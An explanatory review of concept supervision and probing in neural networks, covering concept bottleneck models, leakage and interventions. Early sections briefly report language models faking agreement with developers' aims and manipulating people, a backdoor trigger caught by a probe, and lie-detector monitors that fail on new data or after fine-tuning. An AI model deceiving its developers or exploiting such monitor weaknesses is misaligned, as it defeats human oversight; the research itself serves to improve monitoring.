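# Does supervising concepts during training make them more legible inside neural networks?

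## What it means for a concept to be legible inside a network

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an answer through a long series of intermediate numbers. Anyone with access to the network can print these numbers, but ordinary training gives them no agreed meanings. Concept supervision is meant to give some of them meanings. Engineers collect labels for properties that people can name, called concepts (such as "has a black wing" or "this statement is false"), and train the network so that chosen internal units match the labels. Researchers disagree about whether these units give people a reliable way to read the network or match the labels while carrying other information that misleads the reader.

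Bird identification is a common test case. The Caltech-UCSD Birds collection holds 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained one network on species labels alone. They trained others on the attribute labels as well. These networks had one internal unit for each attribute and predicted the species from those units alone. They got about 3 percent of the attributes wrong. The researchers had to use small classifiers to extract the attributes from the species-only network after training, and got 9.3 percent wrong.

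On that measure, the labels made wing colour easier to read. But Koh and colleagues had cleaned up noisy attribute labels by majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled "black wings". A network that recognises crows by their beaks could match that label perfectly without detecting wings.

The same gap matters more when the concept is honesty. Language models sometimes state things that contradict what they would say by default. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) lists cases in which models faked agreement with their developers' aims or manipulated real people. What such a model writes is poor evidence of whether it is lying. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety methods based on behaviour alone are not reliable when a model only appears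 to share its developers' goals. Researchers therefore want to read honesty from a model's internal numbers, and they need to know how reliable such a reading is.

### Activations, directions and probes

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the previous layer, combines them using weights set during training, and passes on a new list of numbers, called the layer's activations. Llama-3-8B, a fairly small open language model, has 32 layers, each of which produces 4,096 activations for every word or word fragment.

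A layer's activations can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A direction in that space gives each unit a fixed weight. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions that combine many units, so a person who inspects units one at a time can miss those concepts.

A linear probe finds such a direction. Alain and Bengio described the tool in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), and the recipe has changed little since. To build a probe for ambition, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, generated 11,854 short texts in matched pairs, one member of each pair expressing ambition and the other not. They ran every text through a model, saved the activations, and fitted a small classifier to predict the label. The classifier computes

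score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

where the h's are activations, the w's are weights that the probe learns, and b is a constant. A standard function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability.

In a layer with only two activations, a probe for "black wing" might have weights 2 and −1 and a constant of −1. A photograph with activations (3, 1) then scores 2×3 − 1 − 1 = 4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.98. One with activations (1, 2) scores −1, a probability of 0.27. Adding (1, 2) to any photograph's activations leaves the score unchanged because the two contributions cancel. The score depends only on the activations' position along the direction (2, −1), so changes at right angles to that direction don't affect it.

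Researchers train the probe too, so a good score may reflect the probe's own ability to fit patterns. The usual check is to shuffle the labels and fit the probe again, and Barez and colleagues recommend reporting the difference between the two accuracies. A bad score does not necessarily mean the information is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a linear probe can fail on information present in a nonlinear form.

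### AUC and mutual information

The simplest measure of a probe is its accuracy, the share of examples it classifies correctly. Researchers who test lie detectors and other safety monitors often report a different number, AUC or AUROC, which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Suppose a probe for black wings gives two black-winged birds scores of 4 and 1, and two other birds scores of 2 and −1. The black-winged bird scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 1.0 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means chance. Below 0.5, the probe tends to rank examples the wrong way round, so a lie detector would tend to score lies as more truthful than true statements.

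Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. A fair coin flip holds one bit of uncertainty. If a friend watches the flip and always reports it correctly, the report carries one bit about the coin. If the friend guesses without looking, it carries none. If the friend is right nine times in ten, it carries about 0.53 bits. Formally, I(Z; R) = H(Z) − H(Z | R), the uncertainty about the flip Z before the report R minus the uncertainty that remains after it. Mutual information does not account for how hard the information is to extract. As Alain and Bengio stress, a layer can only process what it receives, so no layer contains more information about a photograph than the raw pixels do. The pixels already contain the wing colour, but in a form that a simple classifier may be unable to use.

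### Five properties of a legible concept

"Legible" covers at least five claims about a concept, and each has its own test.

| Property | Test |
|---|---|
| Decodable | A simple probe predicts the concept on examples it has not seen, and does much better than a probe fitted to shuffled labels. |
| Located | A person can name the unit or direction to read before fitting any probe. |
| Exclusive | Among inputs with the same true concept label, the unit's value gives no help in guessing anything else, such as the species. |
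| Used | Overwriting the unit, or erasing the direction, changes the network's answer accordingly. |
| Stable | The same reading, left unchanged, stays accurate on new kinds of input and after further training. |

A toy network shows how a concept can be decodable but fail the other tests of legibility. Let c be 1 when the wing is black and s be 1 when the background is dark, with all four combinations equally common. The layer has two activations, h₁ = c + s and h₂ = s. Because h₁ − h₂ = c, a linear probe for wing colour has an AUC of 1.0. But neither activation represents wing colour alone, since h₁ also rises when the background is dark and h₂ depends only on the background. If the species answer depends only on h₂, changing the wing colour doesn't affect it. Suppose further training changes h₁ to c − s. A new probe that adds the two activations still recovers c perfectly, but the old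 probe now computes c − 2s, and its AUC falls to 0.75.

A probe can recover a concept from a network even when that concept doesn't help with the network's task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered the tense of new sentences with around 80 percent accuracy, about the same as for models trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy dropped to a little over 60 percent, where guessing would give 50. In another test, which used artificial strings, a probe could detect a letter that the experimenters had scattered at random through the training data.

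Researchers test whether a network uses a concept by intervening on the network. One method removes the component of the activations h along the probe's direction w, leaving h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w, and checks whether the answer gets worse. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, applied this method to small networks that had learned to close nested brackets. A probe could predict each position's nesting depth, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth on the harder versions of the task. Erasing the probe's direction did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the single link back to the matching open bracket reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link reduced it by about one point.

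Barez and colleagues point out that a network may hold a second copy of the erased information, so an unchanged answer does not prove that the network made no use of that information. Sharma and colleagues themselves found signs that depth helps to compute where the network attends. The safe conclusion is that the direction the probe found was not necessary for the answer, which is still far from what "the network represents depth" suggests.

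*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a probe of a robot controller failed two of the tests. The probe accounted for 95 percent of the variation in how much of a task remained. But its reading barely changed when the researchers switched the instruction from moving a pear to moving an apple in the same scene, so it had probably picked up only visual cues. Shifting the activations along the probe's direction also failed to steer the robot. Training on altered instructions at a deeper layer produced a probe that responded to the instruction, but it explained only 33 percent of the variation.

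Lie detectors have done worst at remaining stable on new data. Most of the existing probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested had AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on falsehoods that a model told while playing a character. The researchers then built questions on which the true answer broke a formatting instruction and the false answer obeyed it. For example, when asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model replied either "(13)" or "[11]". One probe, trained on plain true and false statements, fell from an AUC of 0.899 to 0.105. It had apparently been tracking obedience to instructions, which usually coincides with truth.

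Further training causes a different kind of failure. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze probes for harmful requests, private data and similar targets, then updated the models. When the weights were stored at lower precision, only 1 to 3 percent of the frozen probes lost 0.05 AUC or more. After fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data, 43 to 54 percent did. Probes refitted on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so most of the information had survived but its direction had changed. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, found that refitting recovered a smaller share of the loss. While a model trained on a coding reward, a frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and the accuracy of refitted probes fell to 0.792.

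A monitor may not need all five properties. Barez and colleagues think that detection does not require proof that the network uses the concept. Their example is a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which a simple linear probe caught with an AUC above 0.99. This is a fair point, since a signal can warn of bad behaviour without causing it. But the correlation must also hold in cases nobody has tested, and a probe that von Klinski and colleagues built with a similar method scored 0.549 on role-played falsehoods, barely above chance.

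### Reading a finished network or shaping it in training

All of these probes were applied to finished networks whose training had not reserved a place for the concept, so the researchers had to look for one. Concept supervision chooses the place first and trains the network to put the concept there. The concept bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues use a layer of labelled units, and concept whitening gives each concept its own axis. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) draws the same contrast using probes. Its probes decayed to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training, and a correction to the probe restored the reading. But such a correction can only recover what the model happens to store, and changing what it stores requires training.

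Supporters of concept supervision expect it to build a dependable interface between people and the network. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that the weaknesses of probes all arise because standard training rewards prediction and never rewards a network for having parts that people can interpret. If a network has to calculate its answer from labelled concept units, those units are part of the computation from the start, and people can edit them. Koh and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the x-ray, overwrites that unit, and gets a corrected diagnosis. In their simulations, such corrections raised accuracy substantially.

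Sceptics expect supervision to produce units that only appear to represent the concept. Training rewards a unit for matching its label and the whole network for the right final answer, but neither reward discourages the unit from encoding extra information. For example, a "black wing" unit that outputs 0.91 for crows and 0.97 for ravens is right both times, but the difference between the values also reveals the species. Researchers call this leakage. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge the risk and describe a "sports" unit that also encodes gender. Its measured effect on the output would be correct, but its name would still be misleading. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) adds that supervised networks have kept predicting concepts after experimenters covered the relevant part of the image, and that small deliberate changes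 to an image can switch a concept on or off.

The two camps agree that labels make a concept decodable on data like the training data and determine where in the network it is represented. They also agree that a strict bottleneck forces the final answer to depend only on the concept units. They disagree about whether a unit encodes only its concept, and whether it keeps tracking that concept when the inputs or weights change, because no architecture settles either question in advance.

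## Building a layer of labelled concepts: concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model places labelled units on the only path from the input to the answer. Koh and colleagues recount that researchers used this design to recognise faces and animals in 2009, before it had this name, but networks trained without concepts soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues revived the design in 2020 by showing that a modern network could include the labelled layer and keep most of its accuracy.

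### From the input to the answer

The model has two parts. The concept predictor, g, takes an input x, such as a photograph, and outputs k numbers, one for each labelled concept. The label predictor, f, takes those k numbers and nothing else, and outputs the task label. In symbols,

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

where the hats distinguish the predictions from the true concepts c and the true task label y.

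A model might have three concepts: "black wing", "hooked beak" and "white belly". For a photograph of a crow, g might output 0.95, 0.10 and 0.05, and f would predict the species from those three numbers. If g gives two photographs the same three numbers, f must predict the same species for both, however different the birds look.

Converting an ordinary network into a concept bottleneck model takes little work. Koh and colleagues resized one layer to have one unit per concept and added a training penalty for units whose outputs differed from their concept labels. The training data must include concept labels, but new inputs don't need them because the model predicts the concepts itself.

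### Three ways to train the two parts

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. A bottleneck model has a task loss, L_Y, and a concept loss, L_C, which adds up the errors on all the concepts. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training with these two losses.

| Training | Concept predictor g minimises | Label predictor f minimises |
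|---|---|---|
| Independent | L_C(g(x), c) | L_Y(f(c), y) |
| Sequential | L_C(g(x), c) | L_Y(f(g(x)), y), with g frozen |
| Joint | L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ·L_C(g(x), c) | the same sum, at the same time |

In independent training, f learns from the true concepts but receives g's imperfect predictions afterwards. Sequential training removes this mismatch by training f on g's predictions. If g often mistakes dark brown wings for black ones, f can learn to give the black-wing unit less weight. In joint training, the task loss also changes g, so a concept unit can come to match its label less closely if that improves the final answer.

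The weight λ controls how strongly training discourages that drift. Suppose a change to the "black wing" unit would lower the task loss by 0.2 and raise the concept loss by 0.5. The total loss would then change by −0.2 + 0.5λ. This is an increase of 0.3 when λ = 1, so training discourages the change, but a decrease of 0.195 when λ = 0.01, so training favours it. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes a standard network with a narrow layer whose units have no assigned meaning. As λ grows without limit, the concept loss alone determines g, and the result matches sequential training.

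*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) rates independent training best at preserving the human meaning of the concepts, though with some loss of accuracy. It describes sequential training as a compromise that also reduces leakage, since the task label does not influence g.

### Two tests: knee x-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues first tested the design on grading the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3, using 36,369 knee x-ray records from 4,172 patients. The ten concepts described features that radiologists use to assign the grade, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second test used the bird collection. For the joint models, they chose λ = 1 for x-rays and λ = 0.01 for birds because these values gave the best task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high.

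They measured x-ray errors as RMSE, the square root of the average squared error. They had rescaled each x-ray concept to a standard deviation of 1, so always guessing the average would give a concept RMSE of about 1. The bird errors are percentages of wrong answers.

| Network | X-ray task error | X-ray concept error | Bird task error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
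| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network, concepts read by probes | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |
| Multitask network | 0.425 | not reported | 16.2% | not reported |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on x-rays, where a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data matched a standard network trained on all of it. On birds, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points for the joint model and 7 for the other two.

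Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the x-ray result, worked out for a much simpler case in which every relationship is linear. They compare excess error, meaning error above that of the best possible predictor. With unlimited training data,

excess error of independent bottleneck / excess error of standard model ≤ ((k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where d is the number of input values, σ_C² is the noise in the concepts and σ_Y² is the noise in the task label. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input values and equal noise, the limit is about 0.5. If the task label is nine times as noisy as the concepts, the limit falls to about 0.11. So a few clean concepts can be better teachers than a noisy final label.

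### Labelled units against probes

Concept errors measure legibility more directly. On x-rays, the best probe on the standard network had an RMSE of 0.68, against about 0.53 for the bottleneck units. Squaring these figures gives the share of each concept's variation left unexplained, about 46 percent for the probe and 28 percent for the units. On birds, the probes made nearly three times as many errors as the bottleneck units. Most bird concepts are absent from most species, which makes a low error rate easier to reach, but the units also had a higher F1 score, which does not count correctly reported absences (0.92, against 0.77 for the probes).

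The researchers also probed a self-explaining neural network, which is designed to learn interpretable features without concept labels. Its x-ray concept error was also 0.68. Koh and colleagues conclude that developers who know which concepts practitioners use should train on those concepts directly instead of hoping to recover them afterwards.

That advice is sound within limits, but the comparison was uneven. Concept labels shaped the weights of the whole bird network and of the last twelve convolutional layers of the x-ray network, whereas a linear probe could only reweight features that training on the task label had already fixed. For birds, the probe used a single layer near the output, where the network may have discarded details it no longer needed. The result shows that labels helped put the concepts in a form that is easy to read, but not that the standard networks lacked the information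 or that the bottleneck itself caused the improvement.

*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on other data and added a multitask network, which is a standard network fine-tuned to predict the concepts as well as the task label. The table gives the average AUC for the concepts.

| Data | Probe on standard network | Multitask network | Joint bottleneck |
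|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 0.716 | 0.784 | 0.837 |
| Animal photographs | 0.991 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| Chest x-rays | 0.743 | 0.748 | 0.744 |

The bottleneck did much better than the probe on the synthetic data, which the researchers had generated so that the task label depended only on the concepts. On the photographs and chest x-rays, its AUC was at most 0.002 higher. On the chest x-rays, the bottleneck also scored 0.224 to the probe's 0.170 on the area under the precision-recall curve, which puts more weight on finding rare positives without false alarms. The benefit of concept labels thus varies a great deal with the data and the measure, and the gap that Koh and colleagues found does not always appear.

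### Concept labels shared by a whole species

The majority vote within each species is also a problem for the bird result, because it gives every image of a species the same concept labels. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that a model could reach 100 percent concept accuracy by recognising the species and looking up its 112 attributes in a table.

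A 3 percent concept error could come from a network that examined each body part or from one that recognised the species by overall appearance. The joint bottleneck named the right species in about 80 percent of photographs. Suppose it did so by overall appearance, and its concept units merely reproduced the list for the species it had recognised. All 112 concepts would be right on those photographs. If it confused similar birds in the remaining photographs and got 15 percent of the concepts wrong there, its overall concept error would be about 3 percent.

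The lookup table also changes the meaning of the probe comparison. The standard network predicted the right species 82.5 percent of the time, more often than any bottleneck. If we looked up the attributes of each predicted species in the table, the concept error would be about 2.6 percent under the same assumption about the network's mistakes, which is lower than the bottleneck's. By this reckoning, the standard network contained the concept information, but the linear probe failed to extract it.

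Saralajew and colleagues compared the species-level labels with the original labels that people had given each photograph. The two agreed on only about 82 percent of photograph-concept pairs. The bird's pose hid some attributes, some differed between males and females, and some labels were wrong because a single crowdworker had labelled each photograph. Counting only labels the workers were sure of raised agreement to just 84 percent.

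The researchers then trained joint bottlenecks on each set of labels. With species-level labels, concept accuracy was 94.8 percent and the AUC was 0.89. With per-photograph labels, accuracy was 80.2 percent and the AUC was 0.64. Noise in the per-photograph labels must explain part of the drop. But if those labels are right, a model that correctly predicted what each photograph showed would match the species-level labels only about 82 percent of the time. A network can score 95 percent only by predicting attributes that are typical of the species but absent from the photograph. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat near-perfect accuracy on the species-level labels as a sign that the network is using cues to the species.

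The x-ray labels have a weaker version of the same flaw. Two knees with the same grade can have different concept labels, but radiologists assessed eight of the ten concepts only in people who had reached a certain grade of arthritis in at least one knee at some point. The researchers set those concepts to zero for everyone else. A network can get many of these zeros right by recognising a healthy knee, without detecting specific features such as bone spurs.

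Koh and colleagues did find that concept labels discourage one kind of shortcut, which is relying on the background. For training, they pasted each bird species onto its own type of background, such as forest paths, and then they shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network misidentified the species in 62.7 percent of test images, and the joint bottleneck in 48.2 percent. The concept units were wrong only 6.9 percent of the time. Several species share each concept, so a concept such as "black wing" had appeared against several backgrounds in training, and no single background predicted it well. Concept labels do not give the same protection against shortcuts that use the bird itself, such as a distinctive head.

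### Correcting the concept units

Koh and colleagues simulated an expert by replacing predicted concepts with their labelled values and running f again. On x-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the task error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. They corrected the most helpful concepts first, having ranked them on separate data.

The effect of correcting concepts depended on the training method. When the researchers replaced all ten predicted x-ray concepts with their true values, the independent model had the lowest error, although its error had been slightly higher than the other bottleneck models' before any corrections. Its label predictor had been trained on true concepts, so the corrections matched the input it had learned from. A joint model with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse when given the true concepts, because its label predictor had learned to use values that no longer matched them.

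Concepts were harder to correct in the sequential and joint bird models, because f takes raw scores as input and no fixed score means "yes". Koh and colleagues had to substitute a typical high or low score from the training data. These corrections helped the sequential model but not the joint one. When they retrained the joint model so that f took probabilities between 0 and 1, corrections worked, but the error before any correction rose from 19.9 to 22.4 percent.

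Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed that it also matters which concepts are corrected. For birds, they needed 43 corrections to halve the task error when they chose concepts at random, but 12 when they started with the concepts the model was least certain about. Correcting every concept reduced the error to zero.

That perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because each species has its own combination of labels, and a simulated expert who corrects all of them identifies the species. On SkinCon, a collection of skin disease images, the error was still around 29 percent after Shin and colleagues had corrected every concept. They suspected that the available concepts left out information needed for the diagnosis. When they hid half of the relevant concepts in synthetic data, 13 percent of answers stayed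 wrong.

When labels are shared across a species, an accurate correction can do harm. Most black terns in the bird collection have black underparts, but a few have white ones. Shin and colleagues found that the model could identify the birds with white underparts correctly when it predicted "black underparts", while correcting the colour to white could lead it to the wrong species. They also found that the common practice of entering zero for any body part that is out of sight raised the task error more than sevenfold on photographs where the model had already predicted every concept correctly.

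All of these simulations assume that the expert makes no mistakes. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests models when a fifth of the expert's answers about birds are wrong. A model designed to allow for such mistakes scored 93.7 out of 100 on the paper's measure of intervention performance, while the other designs scored at most 84.0. A correction procedure that treats every answer as correct may therefore perform better in a simulation than in a clinic.

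### When concepts are only an extra output

Koh and colleagues also tested a multitask network, which used the same concept labels but had no bottleneck. Its last layer fed two outputs, one for the concepts and one for the task label, and it was trained to predict both. It had the lowest error of all the models on the bird task, 16.2 percent, and its error of 0.425 on the x-ray task was close to the best.

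But nobody can correct this network's answers by changing its concept predictions. Suppose it predicts "bone spur" and a radiologist changes that to "no bone spur". The arthritis grade stays the same, because the network calculates it from the shared layer, not from the concept output. A concept prediction may therefore be accurate without affecting the grade.

Laguna and colleagues' results suggest that this arrangement is enough to make concepts decodable. Their multitask network had the highest concept AUC on both the animal photographs and the chest x-rays. Adding the bottleneck forces the answer to depend only on the concept units, although f can still give some of them almost no weight.

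How well a probe can decode information from a network's activations doesn't reliably show whether the network uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in networks that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes could decode the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but swapping those activations had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, swapping them changed the answer even though probes could recover little about the count.

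Intervening on a unit in a bottleneck shows whether the label predictor f uses it, but not whether the unit means what its name suggests. Saralajew and colleagues describe a "curved beak" unit that responds to other signs of the species, so f learns to treat it as evidence about the species. When a person examines the beak and corrects the unit, f still uses the new value as evidence about the species, although the person meant it to describe the beak.

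Koh and colleagues held that probes on a standard network do not allow such interventions, because it is unclear how to change one concept in the activations without changing others. Laguna and colleagues found a partial way round this. They fitted a probe q to the activations z of an ordinary network, then searched for new activations z′ that minimised

w·L_C(q(z′), c′) + distance(z, z′)

where c′ is the set of concept values the person wants and w is a weight. The search finds activations that the probe reads as the corrected concepts, while staying close to the originals. The rest of the network then computes its answer from z′.

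These edits improved the answers of ordinary networks on the synthetic data and the animal photographs. They did not help on chest x-rays, although the probe decoded the concepts about as well as a bottleneck did. Laguna and colleagues then retrained only the layers after z to answer correctly from edited activations. After this, correcting concepts worked better than it did in the bottleneck model. The retraining left z unchanged, and the concept AUC was practically the same as before, 0.744 against 0.743. The improvement therefore came from the later layers making better use of concepts that were already equally decodable.

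## How concept units come to carry extra information

Two coin flips are enough to show how a concept unit can match its label perfectly and still mislead the person who reads it. Let the concept c be the result of one fair coin flip and the task label y the result of another. The flips are independent, so knowing c does not help anyone guess y. A network that receives both results has a single concept unit, with these outputs:

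| Concept c | Task label y | Unit's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Reading every output above 0.5 as "yes" always gives the right value of the concept c. But the output is different for each combination of c and the label y, so it also reveals y. A label predictor that answers 1 when the output is above 0.8 or between 0.2 and 0.5, and 0 otherwise, is always right, although the concept has nothing to do with the task. A predictor with a single cut-off gets y right at most 75 percent of the time, so a linear probe for y would recover only part of the extra information.

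Suppose an expert now overwrites the unit with the true value of c, entered as 0 or 1. The rule then outputs c, and task accuracy drops from 100 to 50 percent. The unit was already on the right side of 0.5, so the predicted concept label stays the same, but overwriting the unit erases the small differences that revealed y.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines this kind of leakage as I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), meaning that the unit's output Ĉ has more mutual information with the task label Y than the true concept C has. In the coin-flip example, the output carries one bit about the label and the true concept carries none.

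Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, produced almost the same pattern in a trained network. Their data were points on a plane, in four clusters centred at heights of −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept was 1 for the upper two clusters and 0 for the lower two. From bottom to top, the task labels were 0, 1, 0 and 1, so the concept did not help predict them. A unit that learns this concept has a higher output for higher points, which puts the clusters in the same order as the four outputs in the table. Predicting the task label from the unit's soft output gave 85.6 percent accuracy, and rounding the output to 0 or 1 first reduced this to 49.5 percent.

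### Why training allows it

The concept loss rises as an output moves away from its label, so it discourages the outputs in the coin-flip table, which have an average loss of 0.23 under the usual loss for yes-or-no labels. But a network can lower the loss and still encode y in its outputs. Outputs of 0.999, 0.997, 0.003 and 0.001 have an average loss of only 0.002, and a suitable label predictor can still distinguish them. This is even easier if the label predictor receives raw scores instead of probabilities, because the two "yes" scores still differ by 1.10, compared with 1.35 for the original outputs.

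Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe the problem with two terms from information theory. A unit is sufficient if it contains all the information about its concept, and minimal if it contains nothing else. Training on the concept loss increases I(Z; C), the information that the unit Z carries about the concept C. Minimality would require

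I(Z; X | C) = 0

where X is the input. This means that, to someone who already knows the true concept, the unit reveals nothing more about the input. The usual loss for a concept bottleneck model has no term for this condition. The coin-flip unit is sufficient because it carries the full bit about c, but it is not minimal because it also reveals y. As Almudévar and colleagues point out, a unit could in principle encode the entire input and still satisfy the concept loss. In joint training, the task loss then rewards any extra information that improves the final answer.

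Almudévar and colleagues tested this on computer-drawn scenes, where the task was to name an object's shape and the labelled concepts were weak clues to it. A standard bottleneck model named the shape correctly every time, while two designs that base their answers on yes-or-no concept predictions were right about 30 percent of the time.

The units of the standard model also held information that was useless for the task. They reduced uncertainty about the scene's orientation by 21 percent beyond what the true concepts revealed, compared with 43 percent for an ordinary network. Concept labels may therefore remove some irrelevant information, but the training loss does not ensure it.

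### Training the concepts before the task

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that concept units can carry extra information even when sequential training keeps the task label from influencing them.

The researchers trained a model to tell whether handwritten digits were odd or even. The model had two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5", but the researchers had removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no". Half the remaining digits were odd, so a predictor given only the true concept labels could reach just 50 percent accuracy. The researchers trained the concept predictor and then froze it. A label predictor trained on its two outputs reached 69 percent accuracy.

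The concept predictor's outputs varied from image to image, even though a constant output of zero would have given it the lowest possible loss. The variation followed the main axis along which the images differed. The correlation with this axis was −0.72 for the "is 4" unit and −0.67 for the "is 5" unit. The axis alone predicts odd or even with 86 percent accuracy.

Lockhart and colleagues ran a similar test without 3s and 4s, and got 67.3 percent accuracy from soft outputs and 50.5 percent after rounding. When they put the missing digits back, the figures were 64.2 and 59.6 percent. If all ten digits are equally common, the true labels for "is 3" and "is 4" determine the answer for a fifth of the images and leave a 50 percent chance of guessing the rest correctly, which gives 60 percent accuracy. The soft outputs exceeded that limit by only about 4 points. Removing the digits had made the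 effect look larger than it is when the concepts occur in the data.

A soft output carries more information than a label because it depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", not just on which side it lies. Many inputs share a label but lie at different distances from the boundary, and those distances can be related to the task.

Mahinpei and colleagues illustrated this with points on a plane. The points formed three groups, one for each concept, and the border between the two task labels cut across the groups. A label predictor given the true concepts was right 74.5 percent of the time. One given the concept predictor's raw scores was right 95.9 percent of the time, close to the 99.3 percent that a network achieved from the original coordinates. Yet the concept predictor picked the right group for only 87 percent of the points. Each point belongs to exactly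 one group, so any two scores determine the third. This leaves two independent scores for two coordinates, so the concept layer can pass on nearly the whole input in a slightly distorted form.

In independent training, the label predictor learns from true concept labels, so it doesn't learn to use these distances. But the units still contain them, and a new predictor trained on the units can recover the information.

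### Concepts that mean nothing

The concepts "is 4" and "is 5" have some connection with odd and even numbers, so Mahinpei and colleagues repeated the test with meaningless concepts, using only the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7. To make each concept, they gave every pixel a random weight between 0 and 1 and chose a random cut-off. The concept was true of an image if the weighted sum of its pixels fell below the cut-off. They then predicted whether each digit was odd or even from the concepts' yes-or-no labels, and separately from the soft outputs of a concept predictor they had trained first.

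| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from hard concepts | Accuracy from soft concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network given the pixels directly reached 99 percent. With enough random concepts, most of the information in the image passes through the soft units.

The hard concepts also did much better than chance, probably because they reflected the amount of ink in each image. All the pixel weights were positive, so each concept was roughly equivalent to "this image has less than a certain amount of ink". Zeros and sixes usually take more ink than ones and sevens, so ink helps to separate even from odd among these four digits. A single concept measures ink crudely, but many concepts with different cut-offs measure it more finely. This would also explain why accuracy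 levelled off at about 78 percent, since further concepts refine the ink measurement but add little about the digit's shape.

Hard concept labels can carry extra information in combination, although this is not leakage in the strict sense, because each label contains only a yes-or-no value. A set of k labels can distinguish up to 2ᵏ kinds of input, so ten concepts allow 1,024 combinations. A label predictor can use each combination as a code for a kind of input, regardless of what the concepts are named.

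Continuous units can pass on features of an image even when the concept labels are pure noise. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* shuffled the concept labels across photographs before training, so that the labels had no connection with the images. On a task with 100 categories, a model with hard units fell to 1 percent accuracy, which is chance. A model with continuous units, whose original labels came from a vision-language model instead of people, still reached 65 percent, about the same as with unshuffled labels. Hard units could carry information in the digit test because the random labels there depended on the image.

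Correcting the concepts then had the effect expected from the coin-flip example. On a task with ten categories and properly matched labels, the researchers replaced 50 of the 143 concepts with their correct values. Accuracy rose from 86.8 to 89.3 percent in the model with hard units but fell from 86.7 to 77.8 percent in the model with continuous units.

Random concepts also work well in larger models. In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) built concept units from CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. Each unit's output was the similarity between the image and a phrase. With 60 random dictionary phrases, the model classified photographs into ten categories with 89.2 percent accuracy, compared with about 91 percent for phrases chosen to suit the task. The choice of phrases mattered more for classifying 200 bird species, where 400 random phrases gave 52.2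 percent accuracy and 400 suitable ones gave 65.1 percent.

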